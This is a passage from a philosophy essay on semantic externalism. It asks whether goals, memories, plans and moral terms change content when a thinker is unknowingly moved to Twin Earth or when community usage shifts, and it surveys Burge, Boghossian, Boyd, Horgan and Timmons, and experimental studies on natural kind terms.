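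Jerzak's main complaint is that the book largely neglects the role of content in explaining and predicting behavior. Many people become internalists because Oscar and his twin would act alike if someone switched their liquids. The Mirror Man case doesn't remove that motivation, since nobody has shown that his two thoughts would lead him to act differently.

### Would XYZ satisfy the goal?

Chalmers mainly discusses beliefs, but in a footnote he suggests that the content of desires is "more deeply two-dimensional." His example is "I wish I were two inches taller." No scenario, taken as actual, is one in which a man is two inches taller than he is. To understand his wish, we have to take his height from one scenario and then look for possible worlds in which he is two inches taller than that height. So the narrow content of a desire is a rule that takes a scenario as actual and returns the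 worlds that would satisfy the desire.

The caretaker's goal then has a narrow content that never changes. If she is the woman in the second row, who goes by the liquid she has dealt with most, the rule requires H2O in the tank on her first morning and XYZ twenty years later. Without a scenario, the rule requires neither liquid. Fodor's function has a similar problem, but here we can supply the actual scenario and get a definite result.

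Wide content gives the same result. Chalmers emphasizes that a thought's actual truth value is the same on both kinds of content, and the same holds for whether the caretaker has what she wants. If the tank contains only XYZ on the first morning, and this fails to satisfy her goal in the wide sense, it doesn't satisfy her goal in the narrow sense either, even though her narrow content hasn't changed.

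An internalist who thinks XYZ would have satisfied the caretaker's goal from the start needs another kind of narrow content. Bourget and Mendelovici's view allows for one, since they accept that narrow and wide contents might sometimes differ in truth value. The goal's narrow content might be that the tank holds a clear liquid of the kind that comes out of taps. A tank of XYZ would then satisfy the goal's narrow content but not its wide content.

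## Whether the thinker could notice, and what becomes of earlier plans

The caretaker's behavior wouldn't reveal a change in her goal, and Burge thought that reflecting on one's own thoughts wouldn't reveal such a change either. In a passage that Kraay quotes, Burge supposes that someone tells the traveler in his slow-switching case about the moves decades later and asks him when they happened. The traveler couldn't tell the periods on one planet from those on the other by comparing his thoughts. Burge still held that the traveler knows what he is thinking the whole time.

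### Judgments that make themselves true

Suppose the caretaker judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." She can't make this judgment without thinking that water is wet, so the judgment is true whenever she makes it. Because the judgment contains the thought, her surroundings affect both in the same way. Both concern H2O on Earth, and both will concern XYZ if her concept later changes. Philosophers call this the *inclusion theory* of self-knowledge, and Bernecker (2025), in *Remembering Memory*, still describes it as the leading externalist account.

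The theory covers very little. "Thinking" here means only having the thought in mind, whether or not one believes it. As Kraay explains, Boghossian pointed out that the theory doesn't apply to beliefs and desires a person isn't currently thinking about, or to thoughts she had a moment ago. It doesn't apply to fear either, since someone can judge that she fears something without fearing it. Bernecker accepts this kind of limit. He thinks he can know in Burge's way that the content of his thought is that water is wet, but not that he believes it rather than hopes it or merely considers it.

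A goal falls outside the theory on both counts. The caretaker has hers even when she is asleep, and having it involves more than entertaining a thought about a tank. These writers don't discuss goals like hers, but we can extend their arguments. Suppose a concept of twater has replaced her concept of water everywhere, including in her goal. She is right when she says "My goal is to keep some water in the tank," because she describes the goal using the same concept it contains. But she is wrong if she adds "I've wanted the same thing for twenty years."

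Now suppose she has gained the newer concept without losing the older one, and her goal is still about water. If she describes the goal with the newer concept, she credits herself with a desire for twater that she doesn't have. She can therefore be wrong about what she currently wants.

If someone told her that she may have moved to another planet years ago, and offered her two drums of liquid, one labeled H2O and the other XYZ, she could be certain that she is thinking about having water in the tank and still have no idea which drum to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted Parent holds that whether people know *what* they think depends on the purpose at hand. She knows what she wants well enough to tell her goal from a goal of keeping sand in the tank, but not well enough to tell it from her duplicate's.

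Sanford Goldberg argues that a person in this position doesn't know the content of her thought, because she recognizes two serious interpretations of her own words and has no basis for choosing between them. Brueckner suggests that she lacks only *comparative* knowledge, the ability to tell one content from its twin. She needs that ability to choose a drum, though its absence might matter little if she only wanted to know her own mind.

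### Did she ever know?

In "Content and Self-Knowledge" (1989), Boghossian argued that Burge's self-verifying judgments are not really knowledge. Suppose that on Earth Oscar judges that he is thinking about water, and that he later moves to Twin Earth and stays until his concept has changed. The argument, in a form adapted from Ludlow, is:

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, he still knows on Twin Earth whatever he knew on Earth.
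2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. On Twin Earth, Oscar doesn't know that he was thinking about water that day.
4. So he didn't know it on Earth either.

Boghossian concludes that the explanation for Oscar's later ignorance is "not that he has forgotten, but that he never knew" (quoted by Kraay).

Burge rejects the claim that Oscar doesn't later know what he was thinking. In *Memory and Self-Knowledge*, he holds that memory normally preserves the content of an earlier thought through a causal connection to it. When Oscar remembers his earlier thought, that thought determines the memory's content, so the memory is about water. He can therefore know what he thought, even though he couldn't distinguish it from a thought about twater.

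Ludlow instead rejects the first step. He holds that present surroundings fix the content of a memory, so Oscar's memories change along with the rest of his thoughts. Oscar has forgotten nothing, since his brain has lost nothing, but he no longer has the knowledge he had on Earth. Critics objected that a true memory would then turn into a false one. Ludlow answered that a memory with a different content replaces the original, so no single memory goes from true to false. Kraay thinks Ludlow's position defeats the first step, but only by making it impossible to remember what one thought before the switch.

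We can doubt the first step without accepting Ludlow's view of memory. Brueckner pointed out that a driver who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when he enters a county full of fake barn fronts, though he has forgotten nothing. Nagasawa (2005) objects in *Externalism and the memory argument* that the argument uses "forgetting" in two senses. The caretaker who wakes every morning in the same state illustrates the difference. In one sense she can't have forgotten anything, because nothing in her has changed. But if forgetting means no longer knowing something one used to know, she could have forgotten something even though her brain hasn't changed.

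Boghossian's argument therefore gives little reason to think that Oscar never knew his own thoughts. But none of these replies gives the caretaker a way to notice a change in her goal. If Burge is right, she can remember what she wanted on Earth, but the memory will seem to her no different from a thought about twater.

### Tye and Heal

Michael Tye and Jane Heal debated the content of memories in two 1998 papers. Tye argued that anyone who accepts the Twin Earth argument for ordinary thoughts should accept it for certain memories too. On his view, a person who is moved to Twin Earth for long enough acquires new concepts that completely replace her old ones. The content of her memory then depends on where she is when she recalls it, not on where she formed it.

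Heal (1998) replied that Tye assumes slow switches get completed. She thinks they probably never do, if we understand words for natural kinds properly. On her account, remembered specimens set the standard for "water", and the traveler still remembers some from Earth. Heal concludes that the content of his memories doesn't change and that he has confused two kinds of liquid.

This would also undermine the memory argument, which needs a time when Oscar no longer has thoughts about water, and it would change what the caretaker fails to notice. On Tye's view, she has a clear new goal and a false impression of her old one. On Heal's, she is muddled about both the present and the past, like a teacher who has always mistaken twin pupils for one child. Kraay thinks Heal's reply to Tye succeeds. The reply is weaker for a traveler who eventually forgets nearly all his old specimens, because it is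 hard to see what would then keep the switch from being completed. The caretaker forgets nothing, so she is a better example for Heal than an ordinary emigrant.

### Pavarotti and his twin

Boghossian's "Externalism and Inference" (1992) moves from memory to reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* describes his example. Peter is an opera fan who once saw Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo. Someone then moves him unawares to Twin Earth, where he spends years buying albums by Twin Pavarotti and reading interviews with him. One day he reasons:

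1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. Yesterday I heard Pavarotti sing.
3. So yesterday I heard someone sing who has swum in Lake Taupo.

The first line expresses a memory of Pavarotti, and the second a belief about his twin. If the name refers to a different man in each line, the conclusion doesn't follow. Yet the argument looks valid to Peter, and he couldn't discover the problem by reflection. Faria (2015) stresses that Boghossian calls the inference invalid only as a step in an argument against externalism. Boghossian is showing what he thinks externalists have to say about Peter.

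Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, later presented the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

- A rational person can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone.
- Peter can't avoid them by reflection alone.
- Peter is fully rational.

The first claim matters to him because it separates lacking information from mishandling it. Someone whose brain was secretly put in a vat last night would have many false beliefs about his surroundings this morning, but he wouldn't be irrational. If Peter has to investigate the world to learn whether his reasoning is valid, it becomes hard to say whether he lacks information or is mishandling what he has.

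Tye and Burge both deny that Peter commits a fallacy. For Tye, Peter has lost his old concepts, so both lines are about Twin Pavarotti and what Peter seems to remember is false. Burge thinks Peter has both the old and new concepts, but that memory preserves content within a piece of reasoning, which rules out an undetectable shift. If the second line takes its subject from the first, Peter's reasoning is valid, but he falsely believes that he heard Pavarotti yesterday. François Recanati proposes that Peter is so confused that neither use of the name determinately refers to either man. Parent objects that this changes the example, since Boghossian stipulated that the second use refers to the twin.

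Others accept that Peter reasons invalidly. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria conclude that he isn't fully rational, because being rational, like being moral, can depend on luck. De Sá Pereira also accepts that a thinker can be unaware of the reasoning he is performing, and holds that only logical and formal abilities are "in the head." Sainsbury and Tye, in their book on concepts, think Peter is rational despite the fallacy. They compare him to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs, that Rudolph is a reindeer, and that Rudolph therefore has four legs, when the last "Rudolph" refers to a man. The listener reasonably assumes that the name refers to the same individual throughout.

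But it is hard to say what Peter's assumption is. He can't be thinking "Pavarotti is Twin Pavarotti," because he doesn't know he has two concepts. Boghossian makes this point about a switched thinker's concepts of water and twater. If the assumption is instead a belief *about* his concepts, many people who reason well aren't sophisticated enough to have it. That belief would also contain concepts, which raise the same question. Sainsbury and Tye later suggested that Peter simply *treats* the two uses as the same, without believing that they are. Boghossian has some sympathy with this but doesn't see when such treatment is justified. He mentions a pundit who boasted that nobody had helped him when he was on welfare and food stamps. The pundit also treated his claims as consistent, though he should have known they weren't.

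The difference seems to be that the pundit would have seen the mistake with a moment's thought, while Peter needs to find out about another planet. This is a good reason not to blame Peter, although Boghossian would say it assumes the disputed claim that a rational thinker can be unable to tell whether two concepts are the same.

### A plan made on Earth

In her last week on Earth, the caretaker decides that when the tank's filter wears out, she will drain the tank and refill it with water. The filter lasts twelve years. When it fails, she drains the tank and refills it from the tap with XYZ. Has she done what she decided to do?

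Michael Bratman's theory of planning suggests a reason to think the caretaker's plan has kept its content. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) describes intentions, in this tradition, as states that control conduct, anchor further reasoning, and stay stable until deliberation revises them. The caretaker might have chosen her pump and drain to suit the plan. If the plan came to be about XYZ, it would have changed without her deliberating.

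That alone doesn't rule out a change. *Beyond Deliberation* argues that memory can alter an intention without deliberation, as when a woman who has chosen a career remembers more and more of its disappointments and finds that the plan no longer appeals to her. But she can notice this change, while the caretaker finds her own plan as appealing as ever.

Burge's account of memory extends naturally to plans. He says that practical inference, like theoretical inference, depends on being able to reuse an earlier step "with unchanged warrant" (quoted by Matthen in *Is Memory Preservation?*). If memory preserves the caretaker's decision as it preserves Oscar's thought, she still plans to refill the tank with water, and she fails.

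Matthen denies that memory preserves content. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the chef at the restaurant Lumière. When a friend tells him that someone else is now the chef, he concludes that Feenie used to be the chef there. He hasn't forgotten anything, but his belief has changed. Matthen infers that memory stores a trace, and that we use it, along with whatever else we know, to construct a belief.

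The same might be true of plans, though Matthen is writing about beliefs. To act on her decision, the caretaker has to turn "when the filter wears out" into "now." If she constructs today's intention from a trace, she might construct it with the concept she uses at the tap every day. Today's intention would then be about twater, even if the decision was about water.

We should therefore distinguish what would fulfil the decision she made on Earth from what would fulfil the intention she acts on twelve years later. Suppose she had promised the tank's previous owner to refill it with water. Filling it with XYZ would break the promise, even if her concepts had since changed. If a decision is like a promise, she hasn't carried out her decision, even if she has done what she now intends. The comparison is imperfect because the previous owner could hold her to the promise, but only she can hold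 herself to the decision, and she wouldn't because she thinks she has carried it out.

A written reminder wouldn't help. *Memory and Commitment to Do* discusses Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form lasting memories and leaves himself notes. When he reads "Find him and kill him," he can't tell whether it expresses an intention, records something he has already done, or gives an order to someone else. If the caretaker had forgotten her decision and found a label on the tank saying "Refill with water," she would have to interpret it like a stranger's note. She would naturally take "water" to mean what her neighbors mean by it, and so misread her own instruction. If she remembers the decision, she doesn't have to interpret anything, which is why Burge can say that the old content survives.

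### Old and new goals together

After ten years on Twin Earth, the caretaker puts a birdbath in the garden and decides to keep some water in that too. One morning the tank and the birdbath are both empty, and she has a barrel that she filled from the tap. None of these writers discusses such a case, but we can apply their views to her reasoning:

1. I am going to keep some water in the tank.
2. I am going to keep some water in the birdbath.
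3. There is enough water in this barrel for both.
4. So I can do both by filling them from the barrel.

She formed the first intention while on Earth, and the second intention and the belief about the barrel while on Twin Earth. The table shows what each would be about, depending on what has happened to her concept of water.

| Her concepts | Tank | Birdbath | Barrel | If she fills both from the barrel |
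|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has gained a concept of twater and kept the old one | Water | Twater | Twater | Only the birdbath goal is satisfied |
| A concept of twater has replaced the old one | Twater | Twater | Twater | Both goals are satisfied |
| Her concept now covers either liquid | Either | Either | Either | Both goals are satisfied |
| She has only her old concept, still about water | Water | Water | Water | Neither goal is satisfied |
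| No fact selects one liquid | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | There is no fact about either goal |

Only the first row makes her reasoning fallacious, in the way that Peter's was. In the fourth row, the reasoning is valid but the barrel doesn't contain what she thinks it does. (The last row applies Field's rule that we interpret "water" the same way throughout.)

Burge's reply about Peter is harder to apply to the caretaker. If we interpret all of Peter's reasoning as being about one man, we only have to count one of his beliefs as false. But if we interpret all of the caretaker's reasoning as being about water, we misdescribe her goal for the birdbath, and if we interpret it as being about twater, we misdescribe her goal for the tank. Burge could say that when she combines the two goals, she forms a new intention to put one liquid in both places. Her reasoning would then be valid, but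 it would no longer include one of the goals she started with.

Ludlow used a similar case against preservative memory. A switched thinker might reason, "I am thinking that water is wet, and I thought so once before, so I have thought it at least twice." If the memory is about water and the present thought is about twater, this argument seems good but is not. Kraay replies that externalists can accept this. He compares the thinker to someone who sees Venus in the morning and in the evening, knows it by a different name each time, and concludes that he has seen two stars.

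Kraay's reply is reasonable for an argument about how many times someone has had a thought. But a caretaker with both concepts also has a practical problem, because if she fills the tank and the birdbath with the same pure liquid, one of her goals will be unsatisfied. A mixture of H2O and XYZ would satisfy both, since each goal requires only *some* of the right liquid, but she has no reason to look for a mixture because she believes there is only one liquid.

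The caretaker who wakes in the same state every morning avoids this conflict. If she decides to fill a birdbath, the decision is gone the next day. And if contact with XYZ can change her concept only by leaving a trace in her, any goal she forms in the morning is about water, like her goal for the tank. Her reasoning at the tap is then valid each day, but it rests on the false belief that water comes out of it.

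## Goals stated in moral terms: a case where content may stay put

The trustee's fund has another instruction from its founder: "Where the rules are silent, do what is right." This year she promised the last of the counselling money to Mei and Tom. Then three other couples applied, and the same sum would help all three. The rules don't cover whether she should keep her promise.

Suppose that when she learned the word "right," her neighbors mostly applied it to acts that honored commitments to the people involved, so they would have called it right to keep the promise. Over thirty years they have come to apply it to whatever does the most good overall, and they would now call it right to break the promise. Nobody has told her about this shift, and nothing in her has changed. If the meaning of her word follows current usage, as the meaning of "marriage" might, her goal now requires her to help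 the three couples. But it is more natural to say that the townspeople have changed their minds about what is right, in which case her goal has not changed.

### Moral words as words for natural kinds

The best-known theory on which her goal could change is in Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), which defends moral realism, the view that moral statements are true or false largely independently of what anyone thinks. Boyd takes "good" to be like "water," a word people used competently for centuries before they knew what water was made of.

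On his theory, roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognizing easy cases, true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. When such mechanisms are in place, the property *regulates* the use of the term.

Boyd thinks a cluster of human goods regulates our use of the word "good." People need friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, recreation and much else. In moderation, meeting one of these needs tends to help meet the others, and mutual respect, democracy and education help hold the cluster together. Acts are good to the extent that they promote these goods or sustain whatever unifies them. Health is a similar cluster, with many parts and some borderline cases that no discovery would settle.

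The theory allows for a great deal of moral error. Sixteenth-century talk of the divine right of kings served kings and aristocrats, not people in general. Boyd replies that such talk could persuade people only because other talk of rights was connected to people's needs.

In an addendum, he says that a cluster can remain the same cluster while its members change, just as a species can remain the same species while it evolves. If people came to need less company and more privacy, different acts would count as good, but the definition of "good" would be the same. Someone whose goal was to do good would still have that goal, though different acts would fulfill it, just as a reporter who wants to interview whoever is president still has that goal after a new president is elected.

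The trustee's goal would change its content only if a different property came to regulate the word. Boyd's theory allows this, and she wouldn't have to take part, because what matters is how the community as a whole uses the word. For Evans and Devitt, contact seemed to matter only if it left a trace in the thinker herself, but on Boyd's theory a trace in the trustee's neighbors could be enough. (Boyd works out his account for "good" and treats obligation and justice as derived from it, but his critics apply it to "right" as well.)

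### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory in papers of 1991 and 1992. Their argument uses two kinds of moral theory. *Consequentialist* theories judge acts by their results. *Deontological* theories hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they would have the best results. As Hambly (2024) explains in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

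1. On Earth, a consequentialist property regulates the word "right." On Moral Twin Earth, a deontological property does.
2. People on both planets use the word to guide action. They apply it to acts and institutions, give it special weight in deciding what to do, and normally act on their judgments.
3. If Boyd's theory is correct, the word refers to different properties on the two planets, as "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth.
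4. In that case, an Earthling who calls an act right and a Twin Earthling who denies that it is right don't contradict each other.
5. But they do seem to disagree about the act.
6. So Boyd's theory is wrong about "right."

The contrast with water makes the argument persuasive. Once visitors to Twin Earth know the chemistry, they and the locals have nothing left to argue about, because each side can grant that the other's word "water" is true of a different liquid. Learning which properties regulate the use of "right" on each planet, however, would not settle whether to break a promise.

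R. M. Hare had described a similar case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals whose general word of praise happens to be "good." He applies it to meek and gentle people, and they apply it to bold people who collect many scalps. Hare thought they could understand each other perfectly well, because both sides use the word to commend.

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) add the example of a real dispute between Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. If a different property regulated each man's moral vocabulary, they would have been talking past each other, which is hard to believe. Boyd could answer that the two men belonged to one community, and that a single property regulated that community's use of moral words. He couldn't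 give this answer about two planets, or about one town at two times.

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, also defends Boyd, arguing that the objection never threatened Boyd's theory because critics overlook its condition about knowledge. For "right" to refer to a property, the property must cause people to use the word as they do, and what they say must also tend to become truer of that property. This makes the trustee's goal harder to change. If her neighbors have simply become careless about promises, their new usage need not be getting closer to the truth about anything. But the condition does not seem to rule out a change, since the town might steadily improve at judging which acts do the most good while calling those acts "right."

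Other philosophers grant that the two planets' words differ in reference but explain the disagreement differently. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell treat it as a dispute about which concept to use, and David Merli treats it as a conflict of attitudes. If either explanation works, the trustee's goal could have changed even though her neighbors would now disagree with their younger selves about her promise.

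### Are the intuitions good evidence?

Dowell (2016), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that we should give these intuitions little weight. Putnam asked readers to use their own word "water" and judge whether XYZ was water, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask whether speakers of an imaginary language mean what we mean. Dowell holds that competence with moral words requires only an ability to coordinate, communicate and gather information with them, not knowledge of which similarities between languages give two words the same meaning. Experiments could show whether people share the intuitions, but Dowell would still ask why they should count as evidence.

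In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu (2019) meets this objection with an example that involves no foreign language. After a spaceship crash, you wake up in an alien hospital. The nurse explains that you come from one of two nearly identical planets. On one, treating people as ends in themselves has regulated moral concepts for millennia, and on the other, total happiness has. She asks whether a bystander should push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, and you say it would be wrong. Later she tells you that your ship came from the planet where happiness regulates "right," so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgment.

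Sinhababu expects that you would not conclude that pushing the man is right. But if you learned that XYZ had always regulated "water" on your planet, and that brain damage had scrambled your knowledge of chemistry, you would conclude that water is XYZ. A consequentialist might readily accept that pushing the man is right, so Sinhababu suggests imagining a home planet where "right" applies to killing strangers.

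This is better evidence than the original argument, because it requires only a judgment about what is right. You can change your mind about water without accepting any theory of reference, which counts against the reply that you resist the news here because you haven't accepted the causal theory.

Hambly describes a moral version of the slow-switching cases. Simon moves, without knowing it, to a planet where "ought" has the same role in thought but a different property regulates it. After settling in, he thinks that James, whom he knows there, did what he ought to do. He remembers that John did the same on Earth, and concludes that both men have done what they ought to do at least once. A causal theorist has to say that Simon equivocates because "ought" changes its meaning partway through his reasoning, as Boghossian said externalists must say about Peter and the two Pavarottis. Hambly finds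 it highly plausible that Simon does not equivocate.

Unlike Peter, Simon would notice that his new neighbors apply the word differently. But as Hambly observes, we rarely decide that people have a different concept just because they disagree with us about what someone ought to do.

A determined causal theorist could accept that Simon reasons badly, just as some philosophers accept that Peter does. Hambly's explanation of why the two cases differ is therefore more useful than the verdict about Simon. If our lakes had always held XYZ, "water" would have referred to XYZ, but what "ought" refers to doesn't seem to depend on our surroundings like this. If "ought" referred to whatever property people were in contact with when they introduced the word, our ancestors could not at first have been wrong about what they ought to do, just as Hambly's parents could not at first have been wrong about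 who Jesse Hambly was.

We can put this in the notation used for narrow content by applying $D(V, W)$ to "keeping the promise is right." For thoughts about water, its value depends on which scenario $V$ is actual. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that a normative concept has the same referent in every scenario, which would mean that

$$D(V_1, W) = D(V_2, W) \quad \text{for all } V_1, V_2 \text{ and } W.$$

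Over time, the trustee's scenario comes to include the town's new usage. If the equation holds, this cannot change the content of her goal.

The published example closest to hers is another of Sinhababu's. You live in a society whose politicians are winning elections on openly racist and sexist values, which you used to expect to die out. Suppose these values turn out to be the strongest influence on moral concepts across all of history. Sinhababu would not then come to believe that racism is right. Boyd could treat the racists' usage as he treats the divine right of kings, as a distortion that works only because people elsewhere use the words properly. That defense fails if the distorted usage dominates everywhere and permanently.

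### The word's role in deciding what to do

If contact and usage don't determine what "right" refers to, Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms*, proposes that the term's role in practical reasoning does. The word "and" is a simpler example of a term that gets its meaning from its role. Anyone who understands it will infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet," and will infer each of those from the longer sentence. These inferences determine what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. In outline, Wedgwood holds that judging an act to be the thing to do commits a person to choosing it, and that the moral term stands for whatever makes such choices correct.

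On this view, the trustee keeps her goal whatever happens in the town. Nothing in her has changed, so "right" plays the same role in her reasoning as it did thirty years ago. The word would also refer to the same property on both planets in the Moral Twin Earth argument. If two thinkers were internally identical, their moral concepts would then have to refer to the same things, unlike their concepts of water.

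In *A Slim Semantics for Thin Moral Terms?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2003) object that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little." The trustee's neighbors used "right" to settle what to do when they valued keeping faith, and still do now that they value the best results. This shared use doesn't obviously pick out either property. Wedgwood needs there to be facts about which choices are correct, and the word's role in settling what to do has to connect it to those facts. If that role doesn't, the trustee still treats "right" as settling what to do, but there may be no fact about which choice would satisfy her goal.

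The proposal also fits some moral goals better than others. Boyd thinks someone could know which acts are good and not care. He expects most such people to be poor judges of goodness, because sympathy normally helps us recognize other people's needs as well as care about them. But he allows for con artists who recognize those needs without sympathy. If a con artist can have the concept of moral rightness, then guiding his choices is not essential to that concept. Wedgwood's idea is therefore more plausible for "what I ought to do, all things considered" than for moral rightness. The founder's instruction uses "right" in nearly the all-things-considered sense, since its purpose is to tell the trustee how to act.

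### Properties that attract reference

David Lewis suggested another way reference could stay the same. Some properties mark real similarities between things, and he thought this made them better candidates for our words to refer to. The property of being green until 2100 and blue afterwards fits everything people have ever called "green," but the word still refers to plain green. Philosophers call this idea *reference magnetism* and the favored properties *natural* or *elite*.

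Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth in 2016. Hambly reports that they illustrate it with a toy theory on which "ought" refers to the property with the highest total of two scores. One score is how many of the sentences the community accepts would be true if "ought" referred to that property, and the other is how elite the property is. If a single highly elite property closely fits how both planets use "ought", the word refers to that property on both.

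We can apply the toy theory to the trustee's town with some invented numbers. Let $F$ be a property's fit with usage, from 0 to 1, and $E$ its eliteness. "Right" continues to refer to keeping faith as long as

$$E_{\text{faith}} - E_{\text{most good}} > F_{\text{most good}} - F_{\text{faith}}.$$

| Stage | Fit of keeping faith | Fit of doing the most good | Referent if the two are equally elite | Referent if keeping faith leads by 0.4 in eliteness |
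|---|---|---|---|---|
| When she learned the word | 0.8 | 0.6 | Keeping faith | Keeping faith |
| Thirty years later | 0.6 | 0.8 | Doing the most good | Keeping faith |
| Later still | 0.3 | 0.9 | Doing the most good | Doing the most good |

So "right" can keep referring to an elite property when usage changes, unless the change is large enough. If one property is more elite than the other by more than 1, no change in usage can shift the reference, because their fit with usage can't differ by more than 1. A third property might also be so elite that "right" has always referred to it, in which case both generations have been partly wrong about what is right.

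Explaining what makes a property elite is harder. Lewis measured how elite a property is by how briefly we could define it in terms of fundamental physics. Happiness might take infinitely many physical forms, so a physical definition of "producing the most happiness" might never end. Hambly quotes Laura and François Schroeter's complaint that it seems incredible for the reference of "what one ought to do" to depend on counting logical connectives in the language of microphysics.

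Dunaway and McPherson instead count a property as highly elite if a respectable discipline recognizes it, and suggest that moral theory may be such a discipline. Perhaps it qualifies because it explains social facts, such as why unjust societies are unstable. Michael Rubin objects that slightly different properties could explain the same facts equally well on the two planets. Alternatively, one could say that moral theory identifies elite properties by explaining what is right, but as Hambly points out, that view is very different from a causal theory.

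We defer to chemists about what water is, but we revise our views about what is right as our *moral* theory changes. Sayre-McCord had already concluded in *Good on Twin Earth* (1997) that moral terms therefore refer to whatever kinds the best moral theory would show to be significant, provided that those kinds regulate our use of the terms. This would protect the trustee's goal from many changes in usage. But if the best theory recognized both keeping faith and doing the most good as significant kinds, the town could still change which of them the word refers to.

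Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains why the reference of "wrong" is stable using a theory of how to interpret a thinker and assumptions about what is right and wrong. The explanation does not rely on Lewis's measure, but anyone who doubts its moral assumptions will also doubt the explanation.

### Ought and ought*

A word with the same role as "ought" might refer to something else after all, a possibility Matti Eklund explored in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). If "ought\*" expresses this alternative concept, someone might know that she ought to keep a promise and that she ought\* to break it. If she asks which she ought to do, the answer is trivially to keep it, and if she asks which she ought\* to do, the answer is just as trivially to break it. There seems to be a further question about which concept to follow, but it is hard to put into words.

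This is a problem for a realist who thinks that reality itself favors some ways of acting. Eklund suggests that such a realist should hold that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to, so that "ought" and "ought\*" could never refer to different properties. An appeal to elite properties may not be enough, because it lets the two words differ in reference wherever no single property is more elite than the rest. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that fixing reference by role does nothing to secure this kind of realism, and that the realist can answer Eklund's challenge without it. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, has since raised the problem for expressivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes.

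The trustee would face the further question if someone told her the town's history and added that, according to the best theory of reference, her goal now required her to break the promise. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth in much the same position, who has both kinds of knowledge and still has to decide which to act on. The caretaker would also have a decision to make if she learned the chemistry, but she could settle it by asking which liquid she cared about. The trustee wants to do what is right, and she could accept everything the theory implied about her word "right" and still wonder whether to keep her promise.

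## What experiments and surveys show about the judgments behind externalism

Most arguments for externalism depend on a judgment about an imagined case, such as that XYZ isn't water or that "Gödel" doesn't refer to Schmidt. Philosophers long relied on their own judgments and their colleagues'. Since the early 2000s, experimenters have presented the same cases to larger groups of people, who agree with each other less than the philosophical literature suggests.

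### Is the liquid on Twin Earth water?

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Each person read one story, about water, gold or tigers. The water story follows Putnam's, with astronauts who drink from the lakes of Twin Earth and then find by chemical analysis that the liquid isn't H2O. Participants then chose the statement they agreed with most:

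1. The liquid is water.
2. The liquid is not water.
3. There is a sense in which it is water, but if you think about what it really means to be water, there is also a sense in which it is not truly water at all.

Among those who passed two comprehension checks, 54 percent chose the third statement, 25 percent chose the second, which is Putnam's verdict without qualification, and 21 percent chose the first. The third statement was also the most popular for gold (68 percent) and tigers (42 percent). When the story described a liquid that neither looked nor tasted like water, 81 percent said it simply wasn't water.

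The third statement may have been popular partly because it is so accommodating. In a second experiment, 182 people rated its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For substances and animals that looked like the familiar kind, the average ratings were 4.7 and 4.4, only a little above the midpoint. People might agree weakly with both halves because they see a borderline case, just as one might say that a man of five foot eleven is tall in a sense and in a sense not. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing whether people do say such things about height. The story also ends with scientists reporting that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification," which practically hands the reader two ways to classify the liquid. (Tobia and colleagues took the wording from another researcher's study, so they didn't write it to get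 this result.)

Two other studies reached different conclusions. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, describes three experiments in which both appearance and underlying nature affected how people classified samples. Their judgments came in degrees, and the more a new sample resembled familiar ones, the more willing they were to include it. This fits the view that such samples are borderline cases better than the view that the words have two senses. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) presented 600 people with samples that looked like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure, and used three sets of questions to test whether they counted the samples as members of the kind. The answers did not support the view that such words are ambiguous, and were consistent with membership depending only on deep structure.

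Since the stories in these studies are so similar, the wording of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Nobody yet knows which wording best reveals what people mean by "water."

### An ambiguous goal

The two-senses account remains a serious possibility, and it would make a difference to the caretaker. *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), by Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, defends a version in which a word for a natural kind sometimes works as Kripke thought and sometimes applies to whatever fits a description, depending on the conversation. "Book" similarly has two related senses, a bound stack of pages and the work printed on them.

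If "water" is like this, the caretaker's goal may have been ambiguous before she moved. In the sense tied to deep structure, the goal initially requires H2O, though contact or deference might later change that. In the sense tied to appearance, it requires a clear, drinkable liquid of the sort found in lakes, so XYZ would always have satisfied it. She never had to choose between the two senses on Earth because one liquid fitted both. Moving changes neither sense, but at first XYZ fits only the one tied to appearance.

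The two-senses account differs from the suggestion that her goal was always wider than her words. It holds that "she wants water" is true in a sense in which XYZ would satisfy her, and that she could say "Well, it's still water" on learning the chemistry.

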